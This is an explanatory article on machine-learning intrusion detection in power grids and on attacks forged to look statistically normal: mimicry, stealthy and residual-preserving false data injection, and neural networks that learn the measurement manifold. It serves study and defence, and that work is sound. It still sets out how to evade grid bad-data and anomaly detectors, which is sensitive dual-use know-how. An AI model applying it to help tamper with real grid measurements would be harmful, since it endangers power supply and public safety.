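# Machine-learning intrusion detection in power grids against attacks made to look statistically normal

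## How grids are measured and what intrusion detectors look for

An intrusion detector in a power grid is software that monitors network traffic and meter readings and raises an alarm when they point to an attack. Many of the detectors researchers now propose use machine learning. They learn the range and patterns of the data from records of ordinary operation and flag whatever falls outside. In a statistically typical attack, an attacker who has a fair idea of what the detector learned tries to avoid being flagged by forging data that resemble draws from the distribution of genuine data. Researchers have tested how far such attacks defeat detection, and how much it helps to check readings against the laws of power flow as well as against past data.

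Intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in a December 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid, according to *Anomaly Detection and Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Power Systems* (Presekal, Ştefanov and colleagues, 2025).

### From the meter to the control centre

Engineers describe a grid as a network of buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet. The voltage at each bus is a wave that repeats 50 or 60 times a second. Its magnitude is the size of the wave, and its phase angle is how far the wave runs ahead of or behind the wave at a chosen reference bus. In high-voltage networks, real power, which does useful work, flows mostly from buses with larger phase angles to buses with smaller ones. Reactive power, which swings back and forth and does no net work, depends mainly on the magnitudes. The magnitudes and angles at all the buses make up the state of the grid, because anyone who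 has them, along with the layout and electrical properties of the lines, can calculate the power flow on each line.

Most meters measure the power on a line, the power entering or leaving a bus, or the voltage magnitude, rather than the whole state. In its 2023 guide to industrial control system security, NIST, the US standards institute, describes how these readings reach operators. Sensors at a substation feed a small field computer, either a remote terminal unit or a programmable logic controller. This computer sends the values by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to a server in the control centre, whose software displays them to the operators. Commands, such as one to open a breaker, travel the other way. This system is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), and it typically delivers a reading every two to four seconds.

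A phasor measurement unit is a faster kind of meter. It stamps its samples with satellite time, so a control centre can compare the waves at distant buses and read phase angles directly, up to 120 times a second. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues, 2024) describes wide-area monitoring systems that watch a large region in real time and give early warning of disturbances.

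An energy management system in the control centre turns the readings into information operators can act on. According to NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, the system's main purpose is to help operators keep track of the grid's condition and let them control devices remotely. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations to keep frequency and power exchanges with neighbouring areas on target. State estimation computes the grid's voltages and phase angles from many redundant, noisy meter readings. Contingency analysis uses that estimate to work out what would overload if a line or generator failed.

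Losing this information is dangerous. NIST describes a possible chain of events in which a broken microwave link leads to a large generating unit going offline, then to a dead transmission substation, and then to blackouts over a wide area. A survey by NATF, an association of North American transmission companies, ranked eleven capabilities by their priority for operators who have lost SCADA and the energy management system. Voice communication came first, frequency readings fourth, automatic generation control sixth, sending staff out to read instruments seventh, and state estimation with contingency analysis eighth. Operators who lose data can see that it is missing and send staff to take readings, but they have no reason to do so when forged data look plausible.

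### Redundancy and the IEEE test systems

State estimation works because a transmission grid normally has more readings than unknowns, which engineers call redundancy. The 27 unknowns in the IEEE 14-bus system are 14 voltage magnitudes and 13 phase angles, one for every bus except the reference. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 readings for this system, about 2.7 per unknown. Its version of the 118-bus system has 700 readings for 235 unknowns, or nearly three each. With this redundancy, one wrong reading usually conflicts with others.

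Attacks are harder to detect in distribution grids, the lower-voltage networks that serve streets and buildings. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020), these grids have few measurement points, and readings may arrive only every 15 minutes or less often. Operators fill the gaps with load forecasts and historical values, called pseudomeasurements. A reading can be checked only against others that overlap with it, so results from a well-metered transmission model do not automatically apply to distribution grids.

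The 14-bus and 118-bus systems are IEEE test systems, standard simulated grids that researchers share and name by their number of buses. Researchers use them because they can't attack an operating grid, which has to stay up. Some laboratories also simulate the communications. Presekal and colleagues couple a 39-bus system to an emulated network of 27 substations and 210 hosts. Each host represents a device such as a controller, a router or a database.

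Researchers who simulate a grid have to invent its normal operation. Hoque and colleagues simulate a 14-bus grid in which every load follows a common slow cycle, with its own time offset and a random fluctuation, and all meters share a single noise level. They list the shared noise level as a limitation. A detector trained on such data learns that load model, but real demand is less regular because of holidays, storms and maintenance outages.

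### What there is to read

A substation might send a message reporting that a line carries 120 megawatts. The header holds the sender, recipient, protocol and message type, and a detector can also log the arrival time. The payload holds the reading itself. The control centre infers the grid state, which the message does not contain, from this reading and many others. It can then check whether 120 megawatts fits the voltages at the two ends of the line.

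Hoque and colleagues build their study around this division. The choice of data limits what any model can detect. If an attacker only changes a value from 120 to 90, the header stays the same, so no model that uses header data alone can detect the change.

Detectors can easily inspect payloads because power-system traffic is mostly unencrypted, though an intruder on the network can read it just as easily. Presekal and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to the delay it would add. Some protection signals must arrive within 3 milliseconds, while the cryptographic operations they cite took about 61 milliseconds with 2048-bit RSA and 15 with 1024-bit DSA. This argument looks weaker for readings that a control centre collects every few seconds.

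### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors apply rules. A firewall passes or blocks packets by address, port and packet type, and a more elaborate one also inspects the payload. Signature-based systems compare traffic with the patterns of known attacks. Presekal and colleagues cite such systems for most of the protocols used in substations. All of these systems are limited because someone must know about an attack before writing a rule to detect it.

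A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. Hoque and colleagues cut a public recording of a grid testbed into half-second windows and describe each window by 34 numbers: 22 from electrical measurements, such as the mean frequency, and 12 from network traffic, such as the packet count. They train a random forest, a set of 300 decision trees that vote, to tell normal operation from five types of attack. Such a classifier can be very accurate on attacks that resemble its training examples, but its behaviour on new types of attack is hard to predict.

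Anomaly detectors, in the strict sense, train only on normal data and score each new sample by how unusual it is. They suit control networks well because automated devices generate the traffic, making it far more regular than the traffic people generate in an office. Presekal and colleagues use this regularity in a detector that tracks traffic volume at observation points across the substations. Its neural network models both the layout of the communication network and how traffic changes over time. A supervised stage then classifies the result as normal or anomalous, so the design is a hybrid. An anomaly detector can catch a new kind of attack, but only if the attack is unusual in the quantities the detector scores, so attacks that keep those quantities statistically typical can evade it.

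Physical consistency checks test whether all the readings could be true at once. The standard check, bad-data detection, estimates the grid's state from the meter readings and calculates what the meters should read in that state. It raises an alarm when the difference between the actual and calculated readings, called the residual, is too large to be explained by meter noise. The check needs a correct model of the grid, including which breakers are closed, but no history or examples of attacks. It suits faulty meters because their errors are seldom coordinated. In a false data injection, an attacker alters the readings sent to the control centre and can coordinate the changes to keep the residual small.

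### Counting detections and false alarms

All of these detectors except fixed rules produce a number (a score, probability or residual) and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The counts below are invented to show how the usual measures work.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack samples | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal samples | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal samples that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that flags 80 of 100 attacks and 50 of 1,000 normal samples has a detection rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a precision of about 62% (80 of 130 alarms).

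A higher threshold would remove some of the 50 false alarms but also lose some of the 80 detections. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) treats this tradeoff as a choice about which error is more tolerable. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) points out that widening its own detector's bounds reduces false alarms but gives an attacker more room to design an attack that fits within them.

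If a detector judges each reading separately and readings arrive every four seconds, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 1,080 false alarms a day, which no control room would put up with. The total depends on how much data each verdict covers as well as on the rate. In their 118-bus experiment, Hoque and colleagues also aim for 5%, but they measure it over streams of 40 time steps. If a step lasted four seconds, one verdict per stream would reduce the total to 27 a day, still more than one an hour.

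Many papers report macro-F1 instead. F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1 (twice their product, divided by their sum), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. In the table, F1 is 0.70 for attacks and 0.96 for normal samples, so macro-F1 is 0.83. This average can hide an attack that the detector always misses. For example, with six classes of equal size, one normal and five attacks, a detector that mistakes every sample of one attack for normal operation but classifies everything else correctly still has a macro-F1 of 0.78. Hoque and colleagues report macro-F1 but advise readers to look first at the detection rate for each attack, the false-alarm rate and, for detectors that work over time, the delay before the alarm.

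### What the attacker knows and controls

Researchers differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. The least demanding assumption is that the attacker has recordings of past readings or traffic, which show what normal looks like. A model of the grid is more useful to an attacker because it shows which combinations of readings are physically possible. Researchers studying false data injection usually assume the attacker has full and current knowledge of the grid's layout. Hoque and colleagues call this the strongest assumption and say it is difficult to meet in practice. They also test attackers who know only part of the layout.

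Attackers in these studies also differ in what they know about the detector. Some know nothing about it, some develop the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real detector, and some can query the real detector. An adaptive attacker tailors the attack to the detector in use.

This knowledge does not give an attacker access, which may extend to a few meters or all of them, and may or may not include the ability to alter network messages. Hoque and colleagues include a "joint" attacker who changes traffic features together with electrical ones, but they caution that a real adversary could influence the traffic features only indirectly. Results also depend on whether the experimenters let the attacker edit the detector's inputs freely or instead recompute every forged reading through a power-flow model. Free editing gives a worst case for a given size of change, but the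 edited data may not correspond to any possible state of a grid.

An attack's success also depends on how far it can shift the grid, or the operators' picture of it, before an alarm sounds. Evasion alone proves little, because an attacker who changes nothing evades every detector. Hoque and colleagues measure the shift in degrees of phase angle. In one experiment on the 14-bus system, the false offset grows by between 0.02 and 0.5 degrees per time step, with 50 trials at each rate. In another, they vary the total offset from 0 to 3 degrees. Degrees are only a proxy for harm, since the same offset may be trivial on a lightly loaded line and serious on one near its limit.

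An experiment can test whether a detector is robust only if the experimenters specify the attacker's knowledge and access, the false-alarm rate and the unit over which they count it, and the smallest effect on the grid that the detector has to catch.

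## Why matching the normal distribution defeats a detector

If an attack produces data with the same distribution as the normal data, an anomaly detector has no difference to find. The idea comes from work on ordinary computers in the early 2000s, and a short probability calculation shows that it limits every detector.

### Mimicry and blending

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that monitor a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file. These detectors store the short runs of consecutive calls, typically six long, that the program makes in normal use. They raise an alarm when new activity contains too many runs that aren't stored. In a mimicry attack, the intruder does the damage using only stored runs.

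Wagner and Soto tried to disguise a published attack on a file-transfer server. They failed at first because the attack used three calls that never occurred in the normal record. They then replaced it with a version that did similar harm without those calls, and a search program found a disguise with no unfamiliar runs, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have helped. They acknowledge that the evidence is narrow. They tested one attack, one server program and one detector, and they checked the disguised sequence against the stored runs without carrying out the attack on a protected machine.

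Fogla, Sharif and colleagues did the same for network traffic in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006). They targeted PAYL, a detector that compares how often each byte value occurs in a packet with how often it occurs in normal packets. A blending attack changes its encoding until its byte frequencies fit those of normal packets. When spread over five packets of 730 bytes, the attack evaded PAYL even at a threshold strict enough to flag 10% of normal packets.

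A second version of PAYL counts pairs of adjacent bytes, which are much harder to imitate. Fogla and colleagues proved that finding an encoding to match the normal pairs exactly is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But the attacker did not need an exact match, because normal pair counts vary so much between packets that the detector needed a high threshold to avoid false alarms. It caught only slightly more attacks than the simpler version.

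In both studies, the attacker knows roughly what the detector classifies as normal. Wagner and Soto defend this assumption by pointing out that the workings of a popular detector will leak and that similarly configured machines behave alike. In the study by Fogla and colleagues, the attacker builds a copy of the normal profile by observing traffic. Such observation is easy on a grid network that sends messages unencrypted.

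### A ceiling on every detector

P is the distribution of the data under attack, and Q is the distribution in normal operation. Any detector that either raises an alarm or stays silent divides all possible data into an alarm region A and the rest. Its detection rate is P(A), the probability that attack data fall in A, and its false-alarm rate is Q(A).

The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV, is the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) that any region can achieve. No single detector can have a larger gap than that, so:

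detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If it is 0.10, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches at most 15% of attacks. If it is 0, the detector flags attacks exactly as often as normal data, so it does no better than raising alarms at random.

This argument holds however the region was chosen. A larger neural network or a longer training record can produce a better region, but it can't raise the limit. Choosing among several detectors at random doesn't help either, because the result is an average over regions that are all subject to the same limit.

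The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best detector for a given false-alarm rate. This detector raises an alarm when the data are sufficiently more probable under the attack distribution, P, than under the distribution of normal data, Q. Designers of anomaly detectors usually don't know the attack distribution, so real detectors tend to perform worse than the best one.

Total variation (TV) is awkward to calculate for hundreds of readings, so researchers usually work with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D. This is the average, over attack data, of the logarithm of the data's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Pinsker's inequality limits TV to at most √(D/2). *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that this limit is no use once D reaches 2, because TV can't exceed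 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^−D), still gives a limit below 1 at these larger values of D.

Divergence is useful here mainly because it adds across independent samples, so n samples from each distribution have n times the divergence of one. To stay hidden for 100 times as many samples, an attacker who relies on Pinsker's inequality must therefore cut the divergence of each sample by a factor of 100.

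### A small shift, seen many times

Suppose a detector monitors one quantity whose values during normal operation follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack raises the mean by half a standard deviation. With an alarm threshold of 1.645, the detector flags 5% of normal readings and about 13% of readings under attack.

With more samples, the detector can average them. Averaging divides the random variation by the square root of the number of samples but leaves the shift unchanged, so with 16 samples the shift is four times as large relative to the random variation. The table shows the effect of averaging with the false-alarm rate held at 5% for each batch of samples.

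| Independent samples | Divergence D | TV | Ceiling on detection rate | Actual detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 25% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 43% | 26% |
| 16 | 2 | 0.68 | 73% | 64% |
| 64 | 8 | 0.95 | 100% | 99% |
| Any number, exact match | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

For a single sample, the detector reaches only about half the detection rate that the ceiling allows. It could reach the ceiling by lowering its threshold to 0.25, where the two bell curves cross, but it would then flag 40% of normal samples while catching 60% of attacks. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound. It allows a detection rate of up to 30% for one sample and sets no limit below 100% for 16 samples.

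At one reading every four seconds, collecting the 64 readings needed to detect a half-deviation attack would take a little over four minutes if the readings were independent. But load barely changes in four seconds, so successive readings on a grid largely repeat one another and evidence of a steady offset builds up more slowly. If an attacker matches the distribution exactly, the detection rate stays at 5% no matter how long the detector runs, provided that the match covers the whole sequence of readings as well as each individual reading.

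### How much damage stealth allows

A real attacker might settle for an inexact match, accepting some risk of detection in return for a larger effect. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) analyzes this trade-off for an automatic controller whose commands an attacker can replace. It calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector, at any time, has a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. It also defines a weaker, graded condition. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its share of missed attacks below a fixed level can have a false-alarm rate that falls at an exponential rate greater than ε as data accumulate.

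Bai and colleagues prove that an attack is strictly stealthy exactly when the divergence between the measurements with and without it is zero. An ε-stealthy attack must keep the long-run divergence per time step at or below ε.

The measure of damage is the controller's error in predicting the next measurement, as a multiple of the normal variance of its prediction errors. In a system with one output, the attack can add at most y − 1 to this error, where y is the larger solution of y = 1 + 2ε + ln y. A strictly stealthy attacker, for whom ε is zero, does no damage because y is then 1.

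Small departures from perfect stealth allow the attacker to do disproportionate damage, though. At ε = 0.125, the divergence of the half-deviation shift in the table, the formula limits the added error to 0.88. At ε = 0.01 the limit is still 0.21, so reducing the divergence by a factor of more than twelve reduces the possible damage by only about three quarters. Bai and colleagues show that an attack can reach the limit exactly in systems whose inputs can drive the outputs along any path. The attacker needs only a model of the system and the commands that the controller intended to send, and gains nothing from also knowing the system's current state.

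Their proof assumes a linear system that does not change over time, with Gaussian noise and honest meters. On a grid, this resembles forged commands to power stations more than forged readings. *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid* (Sun, Esnaola and colleagues, 2018) deals with forged readings. The attacker adds random errors to the meter data to reduce the mutual information between the readings and the grid state, a measure of how much the operator can learn about the state from the readings. The attacker minimises the mutual information plus λ times the divergence between attacked and normal readings, where λ is at least 1 and a larger λ gives more weight to staying hidden.

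If the grid's state and the noise are Gaussian and the grid model is linearised, the best errors for the attacker to add have the same correlations as the ordinary variation of the readings, with the variance divided by λ. The attacker needs a grid model and the usual variances and correlations of the grid state, which past data can supply, but doesn't need access to live readings.

With a single meter, an attacker can destroy much of the information in a reading with little added risk of detection. If the ordinary variation of a reading has 100 times the variance of the meter's noise, a clean reading carries about 3.3 bits of information about the state. At λ = 10, the attacker adds errors with ten times the variance of the meter noise, which halves the information to about 1.7 bits. The divergence is only 0.0023, so by Pinsker's inequality a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches the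 attack at most 8.4% of the time from one reading. Ordinary changes in load hide errors that would be obvious to anyone who knew the true state. On a real network, the divergence adds up over many meters and readings, which reduces the attacker's advantage.

Sun and colleagues evaluated the full problem on the IEEE 14-bus, 30-bus and 118-bus systems. Their 2017 paper, *Information-Theoretic Attacks in the Smart Grid*, gave equal weight (λ = 1) to depriving the operator of information and avoiding detection, and the attack was detected too often to be practical. Raising λ lowers the detection rate, at first roughly in proportion to the logarithm of λ and later exponentially. They also derive a value of λ that guarantees any detection rate the attacker chooses, but the guarantee is conservative by more than a factor of ten. Strong correlation among the grid's phase angles helps the attacker,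 more so on the 118-bus system than on the 30-bus one. An attacker who misjudges the grid's operating point deprives the operator of less information.

An attacker who is perfectly hidden can still do harm. These two lines of work find zero damage at zero divergence because each limits what the attacker can do. Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker does not falsify the meter readings, so a disturbance strong enough to matter shows up in them. Sun and colleagues let the attacker add errors that are independent of the state. These errors always increase the variance, so only an attack of size zero matches the normal distribution. An attacker who controlled every reading would not face either limit. The forged readings could follow the normal distribution exactly, with zero divergence, and still have no connection with the actual state of the grid, which operators could then not determine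 from the readings.

### Likely readings and typical readings

A forgery is safer if it resembles typical readings than if it is the one the normal model rates as most probable. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. Real sequences have about 60 heads, because there are vastly more sequences of that kind. Statisticians call them the typical set.

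*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers this distinction as an explanation for why neural networks trained to model a set of data sometimes give higher probability to data of a quite different kind than to their own training data. An alarm that sounds only when probability is low would miss such data. The paper's alternative test checks whether the probabilities the model gives to new data are distributed like those it gives to normal data, so a probability that is too high can also count as abnormal.

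The same thing happens with the residual in state estimation. Bad-data detection commonly squares each meter's residual, divides it by the variance of that meter's noise and adds up the results. If the noise is Gaussian and the grid model is correct, the total follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. The 14-bus system in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) has 41 degrees of freedom. The total then averages 41, with a standard deviation of about 9, and the standard test raises an alarm above 56.9.

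A total near zero would mean that the readings fit the grid model almost perfectly. Untampered meters almost never produce one, because 41 independent sources of noise would have to cancel out together. The chance of a total below 8 is less than one in 100 million, yet Liu and colleagues found that readings forged by a neural network had totals near 8. Faulty meters only push the total up, so the standard test checks only for high totals and accepts these readings. A two-sided test, with alarms below about 25 and above about 61, would catch them at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

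A statistically typical attack therefore has to reproduce the noise as well as the signal. If it does, the test statistic follows the same chi-square distribution as in normal operation, and the two-sided test flags the attack at the same 5% rate as normal data.

### What the ceiling does not cover

The limit applies to the data that the detector reads. Adding another feature cannot reduce the total variation, because every alarm region available before is still available, and it may increase it. A consistent injection, for example, does not change the distribution of the residual, so any test of the residual alone has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. The attack does change the readings, so a test that uses them may do better.

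Matching features one at a time is also much easier than matching them together. Suppose the readings from two nearby meters normally have a correlation of 0.99, and an attacker forges both by drawing each independently from its correct distribution. A detector that checks either meter alone does no better than chance, but one that checks the difference between them catches 84% of these forgeries from a single pair of readings, with a 5% false-alarm rate. On a grid with hundreds of meters, the attacker has to reproduce all such relations, including those that follow from the laws of power flow.

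The relations also extend over time. Bai and colleagues split the divergence into two parts. One measures how far the controller's prediction errors at each moment depart from their usual distribution, and the other measures how well earlier errors predict later ones. In normal operation the errors are independent, so if an attacker matches the usual distribution at each moment but leaves a pattern in the sequence, a detector that tracks the errors for long enough can find it.

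Attackers also have to estimate the normal distribution, usually from stolen records. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) assumes an attacker with abundant historical data and describes this as a worst case. Fewer records, access to only some of the meters, inaccurate data or a change in operating conditions should all make the imitation worse. But the detector also learns from finite records and goes out of date, which limits how much these errors help the defender. If it is tuned loosely enough to accept a change of season, it will also accept an imitation with errors of about the same size.

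Fogla and colleagues suggest making the detector's features hard for an attacker to predict. Their proposed detector would count pairs of bytes separated by a randomly chosen gap, and it could combine several such counts. This can help when the attacker has matched only the features that a known detector uses, because the new detector can measure features the attacker hasn't matched. A secret choice of feature gains nothing if the attacker has matched the full distribution of the payload, since every choice then gives the same result.

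The attacker's hardest task is to make the disguised attack still do harm. Wagner and Soto could not hide their original attack and had to use a different one with a similar effect. They advise keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, so that fewer harmful actions count as normal. On a grid, if all the data reaching the control centre follow the normal distribution, alarming readings appear no more often than usual and operators respond as they would on an ordinary day. The harm must then come from a difference between those readings and the actual state of the grid, and the attacker must control every measurement that would reveal it. A single uncompromised meter on an affected line can make the combined readings abnormal, if the detector compares it with the others.

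## The physical consistency test and the changes it cannot see

Bad-data detection checks whether any single state of the grid could explain all the readings. Altered readings that fit a different possible state pass this check, however large the changes are.

### Fitting a state to the readings

The simplest form of the check uses the DC power-flow model. Despite its name, this is a linear approximation of an alternating-current grid. It treats all voltage magnitudes as equal and ignores losses, so the phase angles are the only unknowns, and the real power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. The readings then follow

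z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown angles and e is the meter noise. H is a matrix with m rows and n columns that gives the effect of each angle on each reading. It depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties.

In a simple example, three buses form a triangle with identical lines between them. One bus is the reference, with an angle of zero, and the others have angles x1 and x2. In suitable units, the meters on the three lines read x1, x2 and x1 − x2. If x1 is 1.0 and x2 is 0.6, noise-free meters read 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. Because there are three readings but only two unknowns, the readings allow one consistency check, which is whether the third equals the first minus the second.

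Real readings never fit exactly because of noise. State estimation therefore looks for the state with the smallest total squared error, giving more weight to accurate meters. In the DC model, one formula produces this weighted least-squares estimate:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The diagonal matrix W holds one divided by each meter's noise variance. The readings predicted from the estimated state are Hx̂, so the residual is z − Hx̂.

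Suppose an attacker raises the first reading in the triangle by 0.1, so the control centre receives 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4. If the meters are equally accurate, the best-fitting state has x1 = 1.067 and x2 = 0.633, which implies readings of 1.067, 0.633 and 0.433. Each received value differs from the implied reading by 0.033. The overall size of the residual, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is about 0.058.

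*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the chi-square test on J, the noise-weighted sum of squared residuals, as the most widely used way to judge a residual. If each meter in the triangle has a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the altered reading gives a J of about 33. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate with m − n = 1 degree of freedom, so the test raises an alarm.

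The largest-normalized-residual test checks each meter separately. It divides each residual by its expected standard deviation in normal operation and raises an alarm if the largest result exceeds a limit, often 3. Operators can then drop the suspect meter and rerun the estimate. In the triangle, though, all three normalized residuals are 5.8, so the test raises an alarm but can't show which meter is wrong, because locating a fault takes more redundancy than detecting one. A fixed limit of 3 also suits large grids poorly. With Gaussian noise, a sound meter exceeds it about 0.27% of the time, which means about two false suspects in every set of 700 readings.

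The layout of a grid determines how many checks its meters provide. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) considers connected grids with one flow reading for each branch. In the DC model, these readings provide one independent check for each independent loop, and the number of independent loops is the number of branches minus the number of buses, plus one. The triangle therefore has one check, and the IEEE 14-bus system, with 20 branches, has seven. A street network that branches like a tree has no loops, so if it has only these flow readings, any set of values is consistent. Meters at the buses add more checks.

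### Injections that leave the residual alone

Now suppose the attacker raises both the first and third readings in the triangle by 0.1. The control centre receives 1.1, 0.6 and 0.5, which are the readings it would get if x1 were 1.1. The alteration leaves no residual, and the operators have a wrong value for x1.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. Let c be any list of changes to the angles, and suppose the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

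(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The new residual equals the old one at every meter. The chi-square total, the largest normalized residual and anything else that depends only on the residual therefore do not change. The altered readings set off an alarm exactly when the genuine readings would have set off a false one. This is true whether c is a tenth of a degree or 20 degrees.

Power engineers already knew that several bad readings could combine to mislead them. From the 1970s, they removed the reading with the largest normalized residual, estimated again and repeated until the rest passed. This works well when errors are independent, but correlated errors can give an accurate meter the largest normalized residual, so in the 1980s engineers developed methods that test whole groups of suspect readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that all of these methods start by using the size of the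 residual to detect whether bad data are present. A consistent injection passes that first check, so the methods are never used to look for the bad readings.

The result assumes that the attacker knows H and can alter every reading whose entry in Hc is not zero. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) stress how demanding this is in a longer journal version with the same title. The layout of a grid changes often because of daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd in the results. Liu, Ning and Reiter conclude that the attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids", although they had warned of possible catastrophic effects in the 2009 version.

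### The AC model and the measurement manifold

Operators' estimators normally use the AC model, which includes voltage magnitudes, reactive power and losses. In this model, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear. No single formula gives the estimate, so the software makes a first guess, treats h as linear around it, solves for a better guess and repeats until the estimate barely changes.

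The nonlinearity makes the attacker's task harder. On a line without losses, the real power is proportional to the sine of the angle difference if the voltage magnitudes stay fixed. Widening the difference by 4 degrees adds 0.068 to the sine if the difference starts at 10 degrees, but only 0.059 if it starts at 30. The DC model gives 0.070 in both cases. An injection that is consistent in the AC model has the form

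a = h(x_a) − h(x)

where x is the actual state and x_a is the false one. In the DC model the attacker needs only H, whereas here the right changes also depend on the grid's present state.

*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review, concludes that attackers who rely on the DC model are more likely to set off bad-data detection. It also says attackers would find it hard to obtain the same state estimate as the operators, although it cites work on when an imperfect estimate is good enough.

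An attacker with exact information defeats the AC test as completely as the DC one. On the 14-bus system, Hoque and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew both the grid model and its present state. The injection shifted one estimated angle by 4 degrees. J averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack, against an alarm threshold of about 70, and the largest normalized residual was 2.47 in both cases. J was higher for an attacked set of readings than for a normal one 51% of the time, which is close to chance. When they repeated the experiment on the 118-bus system, J was 417 against a threshold of 539, and the estimated angle was wrong by 4.02 degrees.

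*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains the failure geometrically. A set of m readings is a point in m-dimensional space. The noise-free readings that the power-flow equations allow form a thin surface in that space, called the measurement manifold. In the triangle, this surface is the plane of points whose third coordinate equals the first minus the second. In the AC model, it is curved.

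J is the squared distance from the readings to the nearest point on this surface, scaled to account for each meter's noise. Raising one reading in the triangle by 0.1 moved the point 0.058 off the plane. Raising two together moved the point along the plane, which does not change J. J also does not measure whether the false state is usual for the grid. A detector can judge that only from past operation or from changes over time.

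Xiao and Weng use this picture to define the limit of detection. Let g be any rule for altering readings, α the false-alarm rate and τ the alarm threshold. To stay undetected, the altered readings must satisfy

P(squared distance from g(z) to the manifold < τ) ≥ 1 − α

where the probability is over readings z from normal operation. In other words, altered readings have to pass at least as often as the test's design allows normal readings to pass. This is nearly a restatement of the test. Its value is that it sets no condition on how the attacker chose the alterations, and in particular doesn't require the attacker to know h.

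### Learning the manifold from recordings

Xiao and Weng then tested whether an attacker could stay near the manifold without a model of the particular grid. They trained a neural network on past readings and built into it the general form of the AC power-flow equations, which is the same for every grid. They gave the network no information about line properties or, in the main experiments, about the grid's layout. They used the IEEE 14-, 30-, 39-, 57- and 118-bus systems and a 200-bus system. For each, they simulated 1,440 sets of readings with demand profiles from a Pittsburgh utility and 2% meter noise.

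Two detectors, the standard chi-square test and a neural network, checked the altered readings. The network had learned to reconstruct normal readings and raised an alarm when its reconstruction was poor. Both detectors had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Relative size of the change | Passed bad-data detection | Passed the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
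| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

Even for the largest change, the chi-square test detected only 7.6% of attacks, barely above the rate at which it should flag normal readings. The learned detector did slightly worse at every size, which Xiao and Weng attribute to its lack of an explicit power-flow model. The size of the change is a setting inside the attacker's network, so it doesn't translate directly into degrees, but on the 14-bus system the estimated states shifted roughly in step with it.

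The pass rate falls as the change grows because the network has learned the manifold only approximately. Xiao and Weng prove that a perfect network would evade the test for changes of any size, but their proof assumes that the network reproduces every noisy reading exactly. A network that compresses the readings into fewer numbers can't reproduce all their independent noise, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

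When Xiao and Weng removed the built-in equations, the altered readings on the 57-bus system had residuals well away from the chi-square distribution, and bad-data detection caught them more easily. An ordinary network can reconstruct normal data well without keeping altered data on the manifold. For example, suppose the only possible readings are squares, so they are never negative. A network that takes the cube root of a reading and then cubes the result reproduces every possible reading perfectly. But slightly lowering the cube root of a reading near zero makes it negative, and the output is then a negative reading, which no state could produce.

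The attack was easier to catch when it was built from less information. When Xiao and Weng cut the recordings from 1,440 sets of readings to 144, the pass rate fell for their method and, more quickly, for two earlier methods based on generative networks. Knowing which buses are connected by lines raised the pass rate slightly and greatly shortened training on the larger systems.

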